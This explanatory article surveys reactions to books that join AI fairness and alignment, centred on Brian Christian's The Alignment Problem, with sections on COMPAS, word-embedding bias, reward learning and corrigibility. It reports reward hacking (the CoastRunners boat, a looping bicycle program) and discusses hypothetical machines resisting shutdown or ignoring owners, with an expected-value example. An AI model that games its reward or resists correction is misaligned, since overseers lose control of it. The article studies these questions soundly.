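# How AI ethics scholars and existential-risk writers received popular accounts that join fairness and alignment

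## The two research communities and the books that joined them

AI ethics and AI safety are research communities that study the harm artificial intelligence (AI) can do. AI ethics scholars study systems already in use. They look for bias, ask who is accountable for automated decisions, and document other harms to the people these systems affect. AI safety researchers ask how to keep increasingly capable systems from causing severe unintended harm. For many of them, the worst case is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

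Some popular writers have treated fairness and alignment as a single subject. The best known of these accounts is *The Alignment Problem* (2020) by the American writer Brian Christian. It presents racially biased court software, game-playing programs that pursue the wrong points, and the possible end of the world as instances of one problem, in which people build a machine to do what they want and it does something else. Reviewers in both communities mostly praised the book. The general practice of joining the two subjects has met much harsher objections, many from people who were not writing about Christian.

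### Two communities and a shared word

Both communities deal mainly with machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

AI ethics in its present form grew out of work on data and discrimination in the mid-2010s. It reached a wide public in 2016, when the mathematician Cathy O'Neil published *Weapons of Math Destruction* and the news organisation ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Typical problems include face-recognition systems that fail on Black women and hiring tools that mark down women's CVs. The main venues are two annual conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). Universities, technology companies and foundations such as Ford and MacArthur pay for much of the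 work.

AI safety began further from engineering. Its best-known early book, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is a work of philosophy, and the field's early examples were thought experiments, such as a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips because it was told to make them. In the summer of 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated the worry as problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on, such as how a system behaves in conditions its training data did not cover. In *#92 – Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian recalled that people who said at the 2016 NeurIPS conference that they worked on safety got puzzled looks, and that a year later there was a day-long workshop on it. Safety researchers still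 publish mostly at general machine-learning conferences and on forums such as LessWrong. The Future of Life Institute made an early round of research grants around the end of 2015, and the philanthropic organization Open Philanthropy and the AI companies themselves later became large funders.

The word "alignment" came from the safety community, where it means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. By that definition, a simple formula for parole decisions can be misaligned, just as a superintelligence can. The word also spread with the technology. Christian told Wood (2024), in *Brian Christian*, an interview for Oxford's alumni pages, that industry had taken up the academic ideas over the previous four years and turned alignment from a theoretical discipline into an applied one. By then, people far from the safety community used the term for work on bias. Grabb (2024), in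 a review also titled *The Alignment Problem*, told forensic psychiatrists that developers combat bias in their models to try to "align" them with human values.

The two communities both use the word "alignment", but they do not agree on what it means. Lecture notes from Stanford contrast two targets for alignment. One is people's preferences, on the assumption that preferences represent human values well enough. The other is a set of normative standards that suit a system's social role and that the affected parties negotiate. The second target raises questions of standing and power, including who takes part in the negotiation and who speaks for those who do not. AI ethics scholars were asking these questions before they used the word "alignment".

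### What the book contains, and in what order

Christian told Polhemus (2020), in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*, that he spent four years on the research and interviewed about a hundred machine-learning researchers. He delivered the manuscript in October 2019, a year before publication, so the language programs he describes are mostly of an older kind that represents single words as lists of numbers. The public did not yet have firsthand experience of the subject through chatbots like ChatGPT.

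Christian already raises the possibility of catastrophe in the introduction. He compares the people who deploy machine learning to the sorcerer's apprentice, who conjures up an obedient force and cannot stop it. The danger, in a passage quoted in SuperSummary's study guide, is that we get "in some clever, horrible way, precisely what we asked for". He calls this gap between what we ask for and what we want the alignment problem. Three parts of three chapters each follow the introduction.

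*Prophecy*, the first part, covers representation, fairness and transparency in programs that classify and predict. It describes Google's photo software, which labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and face-recognition systems that fail on minorities. It also discusses word2vec, a program that turns words into numbers and reproduces the sexism of the texts it learned from. The fairness chapter covers the efforts of Illinois officials in 1927 to predict which prisoners would violate parole, then COMPAS and the mathematical proofs that some reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. The transparency chapter describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had given such patients intensive care, which kept them alive.

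Almost all of this would fit at FAccT. The exception is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a case from the safety literature in which the fault lay in the reward that programmers had given the player. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in his summary *The Alignment Problem: Machine Learning and Human Values* (2020), lists it among the book's opening cases, where it appears with the bias stories.

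The second part, *Agency*, covers reinforcement, shaping and curiosity in programs that act instead of predicting. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives points, and has to work out which actions earned them. Christian tells this largely as a history of psychology, through Thorndike's early work on learning, Skinner's attempt to teach a pigeon to bowl, and the puzzle of what the brain uses dopamine for. The failures are often comic. Danish researchers in the 1990s gave a program points for steering a virtual bicycle towards a destination, and it rode in circles, collecting points on the half of each lap that brought it closer. Simulated creatures that had evolved to find trees rewarding became so good at staying near them that they starved. Safety researchers call the bicycle program's behaviour reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated reward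 in a way that defeats its purpose.

It is unclear how much of this a newcomer will connect with catastrophe. Shah observed that the links between these chapters and the safety literature are not always explicit, though a knowledgeable reader can supply them. A newcomer could therefore read the part that connects courtrooms to superintelligence as a history of animal training and video games. *[Book Review] “The Alignment Problem” by Brian Christian*, a LessWrong post, highlights the passage where Christian does make the connection. He reverses the classical question of how a learner can collect the most reward and asks how people should arrange rewards to get the behaviour they want.

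*Normativity*, the last part, covers imitation, inference and uncertainty, and in Shah's judgement it goes much deeper into the alignment problem than the other two. It is about reward learning, which means inferring a system's aim from human behaviour or judgements instead of writing it down. The main example of imitation is driving. Nobody can list every exception to the speed limit, so the instructor says "watch how I drive" and hopes the machine learns the right lesson. In another example, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from people who repeatedly chose which of two movements looked more like a backflip. The final chapter covers machines that are unsure of their own goals, irreversible actions, and corrigibility, which means that a machine lets people switch it off. It also features philosophers from effective altruism, including Toby Ord and William MacAskill. The movement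 tries to do the most good by using evidence and calculation, and many of its members regard AI as a leading existential risk.

### How Christian came to the subject

Christian had written two popular books on what computing teaches about being human before he began working full-time on this one in the summer and autumn of 2016. He described the gap he saw to Wiblin and Harris. Bostrom had warned about the distant danger and O'Neil about the present one, and he wanted to write about the people responding to both warnings. As he saw it then, the two communities were "really colliding", and questions that had been thought experiments in 2013 or 2014 were turning up in working systems.

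This rested on a hunch that technical safety and the fairness agenda were parts of one project. The six-parameter formula that recommends parole and the language model with a hundred billion parameters both raise the problem of making a system do what people want. Christian tried the idea out on the people he interviewed, and by his account it polarised them, with about half agreeing. Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems* and now head of the AI company Anthropic, was among those who agreed early. Christian recalled him saying that the connection was underappreciated and that the problems were closely related even at a technical level. When Wiblin asked whose overall view he felt closest to, Christian named Amodei. He also said that the hunch had "aged well" and had won more people than it had lost, though this was his impression of his own circle and he gave no count.

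He gave a second reason for the book's design. The bias chapters come first, he said, as an "on-ramp" for readers who have never thought seriously about the safety of self-driving cars, let alone of human-level AI. Someone who has seen a program send a person to jail because it learned from the wrong data can then look a little further ahead and expect "that sort of thing but worse". This is a claim about persuasion, not about whether the hunch is true. The chapter order can persuade readers even where the technical link is weak, and it doesn't affect whether the link is sound. The two reasons therefore need separate tests, and much of the later quarrel about joined accounts comes from people who are testing different ones.

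Christian avoided open argument throughout the book. He told Wiblin and Harris that he preferred to tell a series of stories and let readers draw the conclusion themselves. He had little interest in interviewing people who thought advanced AI was impossible or a century away, and he did not want the book to turn into a debate. As a result, his own opinion is hard to find in it. Bayesian Investor's blog review *The Alignment Problem* (2021) quotes his sentence about the growing number of AI researchers who believe that carelessness is "literally how the world will end", and notes that he does not say whether he shares this belief.

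He was more forthcoming on the podcast. He expected AI to advance gradually and along familiar lines, thought researchers were more or less able to align present systems, and called himself more hopeful than not. He did not share the view, common at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a small research group with a very pessimistic outlook), that the change could come suddenly and that current methods can never be made safe. But because the stakes were so high, he wanted several hundred people working on that possibility instead of a few dozen. On this evidence, the most successful account joining fairness and alignment came from a moderate on catastrophic risk.

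Christian uses the word "alignment" more broadly than most people in either community. He said in the same interview that profit and gross domestic product serve as proxies for what a society cares about but can stop tracking it, so climate change and inequality are alignment problems too. Wiblin objected that people have long known that profit and welfare can diverge, and that climate change persists because some groups gain from it while the majority loses the political fight or fails to coordinate. Christian conceded the point. The same objection applies to court software. A badly chosen target may explain a program's errors, but not why a court bought the program or why the errors fall on people with little means to contest them. Christian had planned a tenth chapter on how a system should serve many people who want different things, but he dropped it when he ran out of time and space,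 with the book already about eighteen months late.

Wiblin prepared questions on the first third of the book, which covers bias, but left them out of the interview for lack of time, reasoning that listeners could read about those topics in the news every day. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers and has close ties to effective altruism, so its audience was already interested in alignment. Even so, the interview ran nearly three hours and dealt almost entirely with alignment, though the book joins it with fairness.

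Christian's affiliations are mainly on the same side. He has been a visiting scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, since 2012 and is an affiliate of its Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety group led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. CHAI's *Brian Christian Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020) called him a "longstanding CHAI participant" and named sixteen CHAI researchers, including Russell, whose work appears in the book. CHAI presented the book as a chronicle of technical AI safety and did not mention fairness. Christian's web page for *The Alignment Problem* uses one name for "ethical and potentially existential risks", and its first examples of trouble are biased hiring software and programs that decide bail and parole.

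Christian's connection to safety research means that he told the public the two fields were one project while participating in only one of them. This does not discredit the book. He gave a third of it to AI ethics, and his links reach beyond safety research. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' profile *Brian Christian* also mentions a working group on AI policy and governance at Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study.

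### A book that starts from catastrophe

Russell published his own popular book, *Human Compatible*, in October 2019, the month Christian delivered his manuscript. The two men had been discussing these questions since at least 2014, and their books propose the same remedy from opposite starting points.

Russell starts with the danger of what he calls the standard model of AI research, which measures success by how well a machine achieves a fixed goal that people have given it. People cannot write down everything they care about, so a sufficiently capable machine of this kind will pursue its goal at the expense of whatever they left out. In one of his examples, a machine given the goal of de-acidifying the oceans asphyxiates humanity in the process. Under the three principles he proposes instead, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it begins uncertain about what they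 are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. This is reward learning, which is also the subject of Christian's last three chapters, but Russell's argument relies little on algorithmic bias.

The choice of starting point affects how much of a book a sceptic can accept. David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, attacked the premise of *Human Compatible* in his review for *Nature*. Russell had not convinced him that a second intelligent species would ever arrive, and he saw no intelligence in a machine that suffocates people to fix the sea. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected similarly in the *New York Times* that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense and social judgement. A reader of Christian who shares those doubts can still accept the whole of *Prophecy*, because COMPAS and the pneumonia model are documented.

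## How the story connects biased predictions, reward learning and catastrophe

Christian left readers to draw an argument from his cases. Written out, it has five steps:

1. People cannot write down everything they want from a system, so they have it optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want.
2. The proxy departs from what they wanted, and the system scores well while doing the wrong thing.
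3. A more capable system exploits the gap further, so the same flaw in the proxy does more damage.
4. A system that can plan ahead gains reasons to resist correction, because it will score lower if people switch it off or change its goal.
5. If the system is powerful enough, people can no longer stop it, and the result can be catastrophic.

Other writers had applied the first two steps to present systems before Christian's book came out. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) traced the alignment problem to differences between the reward that designers specify and the values of the relevant people, including users and others affected by the system. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (2020) treated algorithmic bias as part of the larger problem of value alignment.

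The last two steps come from Bostrom and Russell. Melanie Mitchell, who had also criticised Russell's book, explained their reasoning in a 2022 column for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* Bostrom relied on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine could have a stupid aim. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that an intelligent agent will promote its own survival, improve itself and acquire resources whenever this makes it more likely to achieve its goal. A machine built to make paperclips would make fewer if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it has no fear of death or ill will towards anyone.

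### Gender bias in word embeddings

A word embedding gives each word a list of numbers, which programs treat as a position in space. A training program calculates the numbers from which words appear near each other in a large body of text, without being given definitions. Words with similar meanings end up close together, and the differences between positions capture relationships between words. For example, if a program subtracts "man" from "king" and adds "woman", the nearest word is "queen".

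*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied a word2vec embedding trained on Google News articles, which represents each of three million words and phrases as 300 numbers. The arithmetic that completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen" completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". It also paired father with doctor and mother with nurse. The researchers then measured where occupations fell on a line between "he" and "she". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female extreme, and maestro, skipper and protégé were at the male extreme.

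To check that these patterns matched stereotypes people hold, the researchers had ten American crowd workers judge each analogy the embedding generated. At least half of the workers called pairs such as sewing and carpentry, or nurse and surgeon, stereotyped. The workers judged queen and king to be an appropriate pair. Some of the bias was indirect. For example, "receptionist" lay much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because both "receptionist" and "softball" have female associations.

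The harm comes when engineers build the embedding into another system. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined a search engine that uses an embedding to find computer science students at a university. Two students' pages are identical except that one says John and the other says Mary. Because the embedding places computing terms closer to male names, the search engine ranks John's page higher. The example was hypothetical, but researchers had already shown that embeddings could improve search results.

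The case fits the start of the five-step argument fairly well. The training program optimises a measure of which words occur together, and engineers use the result as a stand-in for what words mean. It is less clear that the system has done the wrong thing. *[Book Review] “The Alignment Problem” by Brian Christian*, the LessWrong post, points out that nurses are overwhelmingly female, so a language that did not reflect this would misdescribe the world. On that view, the embedding is accurate, but accuracy conflicts with fairness.

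Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a repair that answers part of this objection. They separated words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", from words that are not, such as "nurse". Their method moves "nurse" to an equal distance from "he" and "she" and leaves "queen" close to "woman". But someone has to decide that an occupation should carry no gender even when most of the people in it are women. No one can settle that from the news articles, because it depends on how people want the program to treat women and men.

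### The dispute over COMPAS

The COMPAS argument was also about what people want, and in this case a line of algebra can prove that the things they want conflict. ProPublica reported in 2016 that the program was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated Black people low-risk about half as often as white people.

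Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, answered with a different measure. Among defendants the program rated high-risk, about the same share of Black and white people went on to reoffend, a property statisticians call predictive parity. A judge could therefore read the label the same way for both groups. ProPublica was asking for error rate balance, which requires the program to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups.

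Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides had measured correctly. She used ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants whom COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The program satisfied predictive parity at any reasonable cutoff for "high-risk" and failed error rate balance at every cutoff. She then proved that the failure was unavoidable, using an identity that holds for any program that sorts people into high-risk and low-risk:

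FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people who reoffend although the program rated them low-risk.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who do not reoffend although the program rated them high-risk.

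Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people each. Half of the people in group A reoffend, and 30% of those in group B do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high-risk and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Rated high-risk and do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

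An FNR of 0.4 means that the program rates 60% of reoffenders as high-risk, which is 300 people in group A and 180 in group B. A PPV of 0.6 means that it makes two wrong high-risk ratings for every three right ones, so it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in group A who don't reoffend and 120 of the 700 in group B. Someone who doesn't reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk in group A as in group B, although the program is equally reliable in both groups by Northpointe's measure.

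The two false positive rates can be made equal, but only by giving up something else. If group A's rate is lowered to 17% and the PPV stays at 0.6, the program will miss about 74% of the people in group A who reoffend. If both error rates are the same in the two groups, a high-risk rating will be right 78% of the time in group A and 60% in group B, so the same label will mean different things. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the high-risk label is never wrong.

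In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. To give both groups the white defendants' false positive rate while keeping positive predictive value (PPV) equal, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the PPV differ between groups, for example by using different cutoffs. She described fairness as a social and ethical concept, which no statistical criterion can settle.

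A second problem with COMPAS is that it relies on a proxy. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the data record only who was caught. Chouldechova cited FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the measured base rates are wrong and so is every fairness test that relies on them.

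In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), the philosopher Travis LaCroix describes a worse version of this in predictive policing, where software decides where to send officers. The software learns from arrest records, which are a better measure of what the police did than of where crimes happened. Officers go where earlier officers made arrests and make more arrests there, so the next version of the software rates the same streets as even more dangerous. The damage grows over time, as in the third step of Christian's argument, but it grows because the software learns from data that its own recommendations helped to produce, not because the software has become more capable.

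Better records could reduce the error that comes from using recorded crime as a proxy for actual crime, but ProPublica's and Northpointe's definitions of fairness would still conflict. ProPublica compared error rates across groups, while Northpointe held that a given score should mean the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. If two groups actually reoffend at different rates, a program with perfect data but imperfect predictions cannot meet both standards.

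### The boat that scored without finishing

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, by contrast, most people would agree that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes how the company trained a program to play it. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect success in the race, so it used the game to test how well its programs could drive.

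The program found a lagoon where it could steer its boat in a wide circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored 20% more than human players on average.

A small table shows how this can happen. These scores are invented:

| Plan | Points for a clumsy driver | Points for a skilled driver | Finishes the race |
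|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the course | 300 | 500 | Yes |
| Circle in the lagoon | 200 | 600 | No |

A clumsy program gets the most points by racing, so its designers see nothing wrong with the reward. Once the program can time its turns, it earns more points by circling in the lagoon, so it stops racing even though the reward hasn't changed. The designers could add 150 points for crossing the finish line. The race would then earn 650, and the program would return to it. But the lagoon's targets keep reappearing, so a more skilled program might earn 700 there and stop racing again.

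DeepMind (2020) explained the CoastRunners boat in terms of reward shaping, which means giving a program small rewards along the way because the final reward is too rare to learn from. Shaping is safe if the program loses as many points by undoing its progress as it gained by making it, so that a full circle earns nothing. Neither the targets in CoastRunners nor the points in the Danish bicycle experiment worked this way. In the bicycle experiment, the program lost no points for riding away from the destination.

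OpenAI's post reports on one trained program and does not compare weaker and stronger ones, so it offers only suggestive evidence for the third step. Christian's book has a better example of that step in the simulated creatures that starved among the trees. David Ackley and Michael Littman let the creatures' rewards evolve over seven million time steps. A taste for trees kept the creatures safe from predators, but each one also learned during its lifetime and became too good at satisfying that taste. In the passage that Shah reproduces, Christian explains that the reward was best for these creatures as long as they were not too good at maximising it. Evolution never corrected the fault, because the creatures starved only after they had reproduced.

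This is a simulation with very simple creatures, and it doesn't show how often skill makes a proxy worse. Greater skill at driving, for example, usually causes no such problem. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) addresses the general question with a mathematical model in which people care about many things, a machine's reward covers only some of them, and resources are limited. Anything the machine uses for what it is rewarded for is no longer available for the rest. The third step is therefore more plausible where improving one thing takes a lot away from the others.

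### Why uncertainty might make a machine accept correction

Clark and Amodei suggested that the boat could learn from human players instead of from the score. Since the vast majority of people would try to finish the race, a program that imitated them would too. Inverse reinforcement learning goes beyond imitation by inferring what system of points would explain the players' behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a way of awarding points and looks for the behaviour that earns the most. If good players pass the lagoon without stopping, they probably value finishing more than hitting targets.

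Christian told Wiblin and Harris that children can do something similar at about 18 months. A child who sees an adult with full hands trying to open a cabinet will walk over and open it for them, years before understanding that other people can hold different beliefs.

Observed behaviour is rarely enough to identify a single goal. A player who hurries to the finish might enjoy winning or might just want the game to be over, so it is sensible to infer a range of possible goals, some more probable than others. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues applied the same idea to rewards that designers write down, and called it inverse reward design. The machine treats the written reward as evidence of what its designers want. They wrote it with certain situations in mind, so if the machine meets a very different one, such as a lagoon full of reappearing targets, there is reason for it to stop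 and request guidance.

This matters for the fourth step because a machine that is unsure of its goal can gain by letting people stop it. Suppose, for example, that a machine's plan has an 80% chance of being what its owner wants and a 20% chance of being a mistake. She gains 10 points if the plan is right and loses 20 if it is wrong.

- If the machine disables its off switch and goes ahead, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points.
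- If it leaves the switch alone, and the owner stops the plan only when it is a mistake, it can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points.

The machine's score depends on how well its owner does, so it scores higher when the switch works. If it were certain that the plan was right, it would expect 10 points whether or not the switch worked, so the switch would not improve its expected score. A person reaching for the switch is only an obstacle to a machine with a fixed goal, but gives a machine that is uncertain about its goal information about what that goal is.

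The result depends on the owner's judgement. If she makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, leaving her in control is worth only 3.2 points, and the machine does better by ignoring her. Sometimes ignoring a person is right. In Christian's example, a driver reaching for a drink knocks the autopilot's disengage button with an elbow. A car that noticed nobody was holding the wheel should probably keep driving. But the same rule would also let a machine ignore an instruction that it had wrongly classified as a mistake. Uncertainty about the goal makes a machine more likely to accept correction only as long as it remains uncertain and expects people to know better.

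Mitchell doubts that machines can learn the important goals this way. She quotes Christian's claim that it is no great stretch to go from teaching a robot a backflip to teaching it helpfulness or kindness, and says this underestimates the challenge. People want a machine to be truthful, for example, but also to protect people's privacy, avoid insulting them and keep them safe, and nobody can list in advance when each of these should take priority. People also act against their own values, and their values change over a lifetime. She thinks a machine must be able to grasp humanlike concepts before anyone can teach it ethical ones, and she regards this as AI's most important open problem.

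Since Mitchell's column appeared in 2022, developers have taken the approach Christian described much further. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its output, is now a standard way of making language models more helpful. This is some evidence for Christian, since helpfulness is much vaguer than a backflip. It doesn't show that the models have the concepts Mitchell thinks they need, because a system can also earn approval by producing whatever its judges tend to like. LaCroix objects instead that the method aims at the average of people's preferences and so erases real disagreements. In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, he also argues that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication, which would mean that a machine can't learn enough just by watching.

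### Where the links are weak

None of Christian's main cases supports the whole argument:

| Case | Optimises a proxy | Proxy departs from the aim | Greater skill makes it worse | Resists correction | Leads to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | Yes | Disputed | No evidence | No | No |
| COMPAS | Yes | Partly | No evidence | No | No |
| Pneumonia model | Yes | Yes | No evidence | No | No |
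| CoastRunners boat | Yes | Yes | Suggestive | No | No |
| Tree-loving creatures | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The pneumonia model, which rated asthma patients as low-risk, shows most clearly what is odd about COMPAS. A hospital that followed the model would have sent those patients home. When the researchers showed the rule to doctors, they explained the mistake at once. Nobody argued that asthma patients should get less care, so the model had failed to serve an aim that everyone shared.

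In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica and Northpointe both knew what the program did, but they disagreed about what a fair program should do. Bayesian Investor noted in his review that people who try to turn fairness into precise criteria find that their intuitions conflict. A perfectly obedient machine would not settle the dispute, because somebody would still have to decide whose version of fairness it should obey. Alignment, in the safety community's usual sense, starts after that decision. AI ethics scholars mostly study how people make the decision and who is left out of it.

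COMPAS also differs from the boat because it only gives a defendant a score from 1 to 10, and a judge decides what happens next. The program has no plan that a judge could interrupt, and it receives no reward for staying in use. If a court keeps using a bad risk score for years, that is because of choices made by the court and the company that sells the score. Making the score more accurate would not give the program an incentive to resist replacement.

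Predictors and agents are different kinds of system, but a company can turn one into the other in a product that people already use. Social media companies used to predict how likely a user was to tap on a notification and send the ones with the best odds. So many notifications annoyed people, and some turned them off. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that companies such as Facebook had therefore switched to reinforcement learning, the same method that DeepMind had used to master Atari games. "We are the Atari game in that situation," he said. The new system takes into account that a user who turns notifications off will yield no more points, so it chooses its actions for their effect on what people do later.

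Even so, the notification system is far from resisting correction. The bias cases show that designers often choose bad proxies and notice too late, and we can reasonably expect designers of more powerful systems to do the same. But the cases provide no evidence for the last two steps, so the unfairness of COMPAS is not a sound reason to accept the danger of catastrophe, even if that danger is real. Evidence about whether more powerful systems would resist correction has to come from theory, or from systems that act over long periods, such as the AI agents involved in the security incidents of 2026.

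Critics of the theory include Mitchell, who objects that Bostrom and Russell imagine a machine that surpasses people at every cognitive task yet lacks common sense and needs someone to give it a goal. She argues that human intelligence is tied to people's goals, their sense of self and the society they grew up in, and she sees nothing in current psychology or neuroscience to suggest that it could be separated from them. She thinks a generally intelligent machine would more likely have to develop its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing.

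Mitchell's argument gives good reason to doubt that people can simply insert a goal into such a machine, but less reason to feel safe. If a machine's goals grew out of its upbringing, its designers would have even less control over them, and staying switched on could still help it achieve most of them. The argument weakens the idea of a brilliant machine with a foolish aim, such as the paperclip maker, more than it weakens the general worry that machines might resist being switched off.

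### LaCroix's attempt to define alignment for present systems

Another response is to accept the first half of the argument without relying on the second, as LaCroix does in his textbook *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2025). He considers value alignment one of the most pressing issues in AI ethics, but his reasons don't depend on what a superintelligence might do, a subject he puts in an appendix.

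His definition comes from economics. A principal-agent problem can arise when one person, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, as a client does with a lawyer. The agent may have different interests, or may know things that the principal does not. LaCroix puts an AI system in the agent's place. An alignment problem can then arise whenever a person delegates a task to the system and either its objective differs from the person's real one or the person lacks information about it. He sorts the resulting problems along three "axes":

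- **Objectives:** the system optimises a poor proxy. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), written to accompany the book, puts CoastRunners here.
- **Information:** people cannot see or check what the system is doing, as with a neural network whose workings are too complex to follow.
- **Principals:** several people or groups have a stake in the system and want different things from it.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might pursue its stated objective perfectly and openly, but still serve a company at the public's expense. In his 2026 paper at the FAccT conference, LaCroix concludes that alignment is always relative to somebody. He thinks the useful question is whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", and that talk of solving the alignment problem is a category mistake.

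This fits COMPAS better than Christian's definition does. The arrest records belong under objectives. The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe looks more like a conflict between principals, although the book treats bias and fairness mainly under objectives.

LaCroix also gives a different account of why problems worsen as AI advances. He expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, spread into more areas of life and affect more kinds of people, because the systems become harder to inspect and the people affected disagree more. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which has a narrow, well-defined task and few people with competing claims on it. On this account, a system can cause growing trouble without finding a cleverer way to exploit its reward. He presents this as a claim about the problem's structure, not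 a theorem, and his evidence consists of examples.

In his review, *Travis LaCroix’s Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Rune Nyrup (2026) fully accepts about a third of LaCroix's account, the part about objectives. He thinks it replaces loose talk of machines having values with a well-defined class of problems, and that it applies to both existing and future technologies. This endorses the first two steps of Christian's argument, and Nyrup has no stake in the other three.

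He is less convinced by the comparison with economics. A lawyer usually knows more about her own work than her client does, which makes the client vulnerable. But an AI system may have no information about its own behaviour, or may be unable to use that information as a person would, so the comparison risks making the machine seem more human than it is.

Nyrup mainly objects that LaCroix applies the principals axis too broadly by including harms to people who never use the technology, such as environmental damage. He imagines a child killed in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. Her death is a grave injustice, but she delegated no task to any AI system, and that exclusion is part of what makes it unjust. He would rather keep "value alignment" for problems with objectives and treat it as one part of a broader class of problems that arise when people delegate tasks to machines.

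Nyrup says this may be a "terminological quibble", but the definition determines which cases belong in an account that joins fairness and alignment. Under his narrower definition, the boat, the pneumonia model and the use of arrest records to measure crime are all alignment problems, but the choice between ProPublica's and Northpointe's ideas of fairness is not.

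## How reviewers in each community received The Alignment Problem

Reviewers of Christian's book mostly judged it as popular science, whereas Nyrup was testing a definition that one philosopher had proposed to others. Nearly all the reviewers liked the book, including two who said they had expected not to. But they admired different parts of it, and some of the warmest praise came from reviewers who doubted the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe or never mentioned it.

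### Dignum's review in *Nature*

Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, published the main review from AI ethics in *Nature* in May 2021. She has worked on AI since the 1980s, wrote a much-cited textbook on using it responsibly, and has advised the European Commission and the United Nations (Tarnoff, 2026, *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?*).

Dignum reviewed *The Alignment Problem* together with Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*. Crawford describes the mines that supply the AI industry's minerals and the workers who label its data, and she examines who is harmed by AI and who profits from it. Christian writes about the researchers trying to make AI systems do what people intend. Dignum's review of his book was favourable, and Christian's web page quotes *Nature* calling it "meticulously researched and superbly written". But Dignum looked to education and social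 change for remedies more than to technical fixes.

Dignum differs here from Christian, whose main characters look for technical fixes. Her preference suits COMPAS, where the two sides disagreed about what fairness requires. It suits the CoastRunners boat less well, because the boat needed a better reward.

Her later book, *The AI Paradox*, suggests that she would also reject the end of Christian's story. She compares expecting AI to match or surpass human intelligence to expecting aeroplanes to lay eggs because they keep getting better at flying. In her view, human intelligence grew out of cooperation, and people control AI because they build it. Tarnoff does not worry about AI killing everyone either, but he thinks it is too quick to conclude that people control AI because they build it. Engineers can open up a car and see how it works, but the developers of a large language model cannot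 say precisely why it gave a particular answer.

Dignum published these opinions about five years after the *Nature* review, so they are only indirect evidence of what she thought in 2021. If she already held them, she recommended a book that ends by discussing a danger she considered absurd. That would be consistent, because a reader can learn a lot from Christian about biased software without believing that anyone will build a superintelligence.

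### Reviews by AI safety writers

Rohin Shah published his review on 6 October 2020, the day the book came out. He had written his doctorate at CHAI, the Berkeley group with which Christian is affiliated. He already knew most of the ideas in the book, and often knew who had thought of them first. He enjoyed learning how those people had arrived at their ideas, and he compared the book to a well-organised literature survey that was also fun to read.

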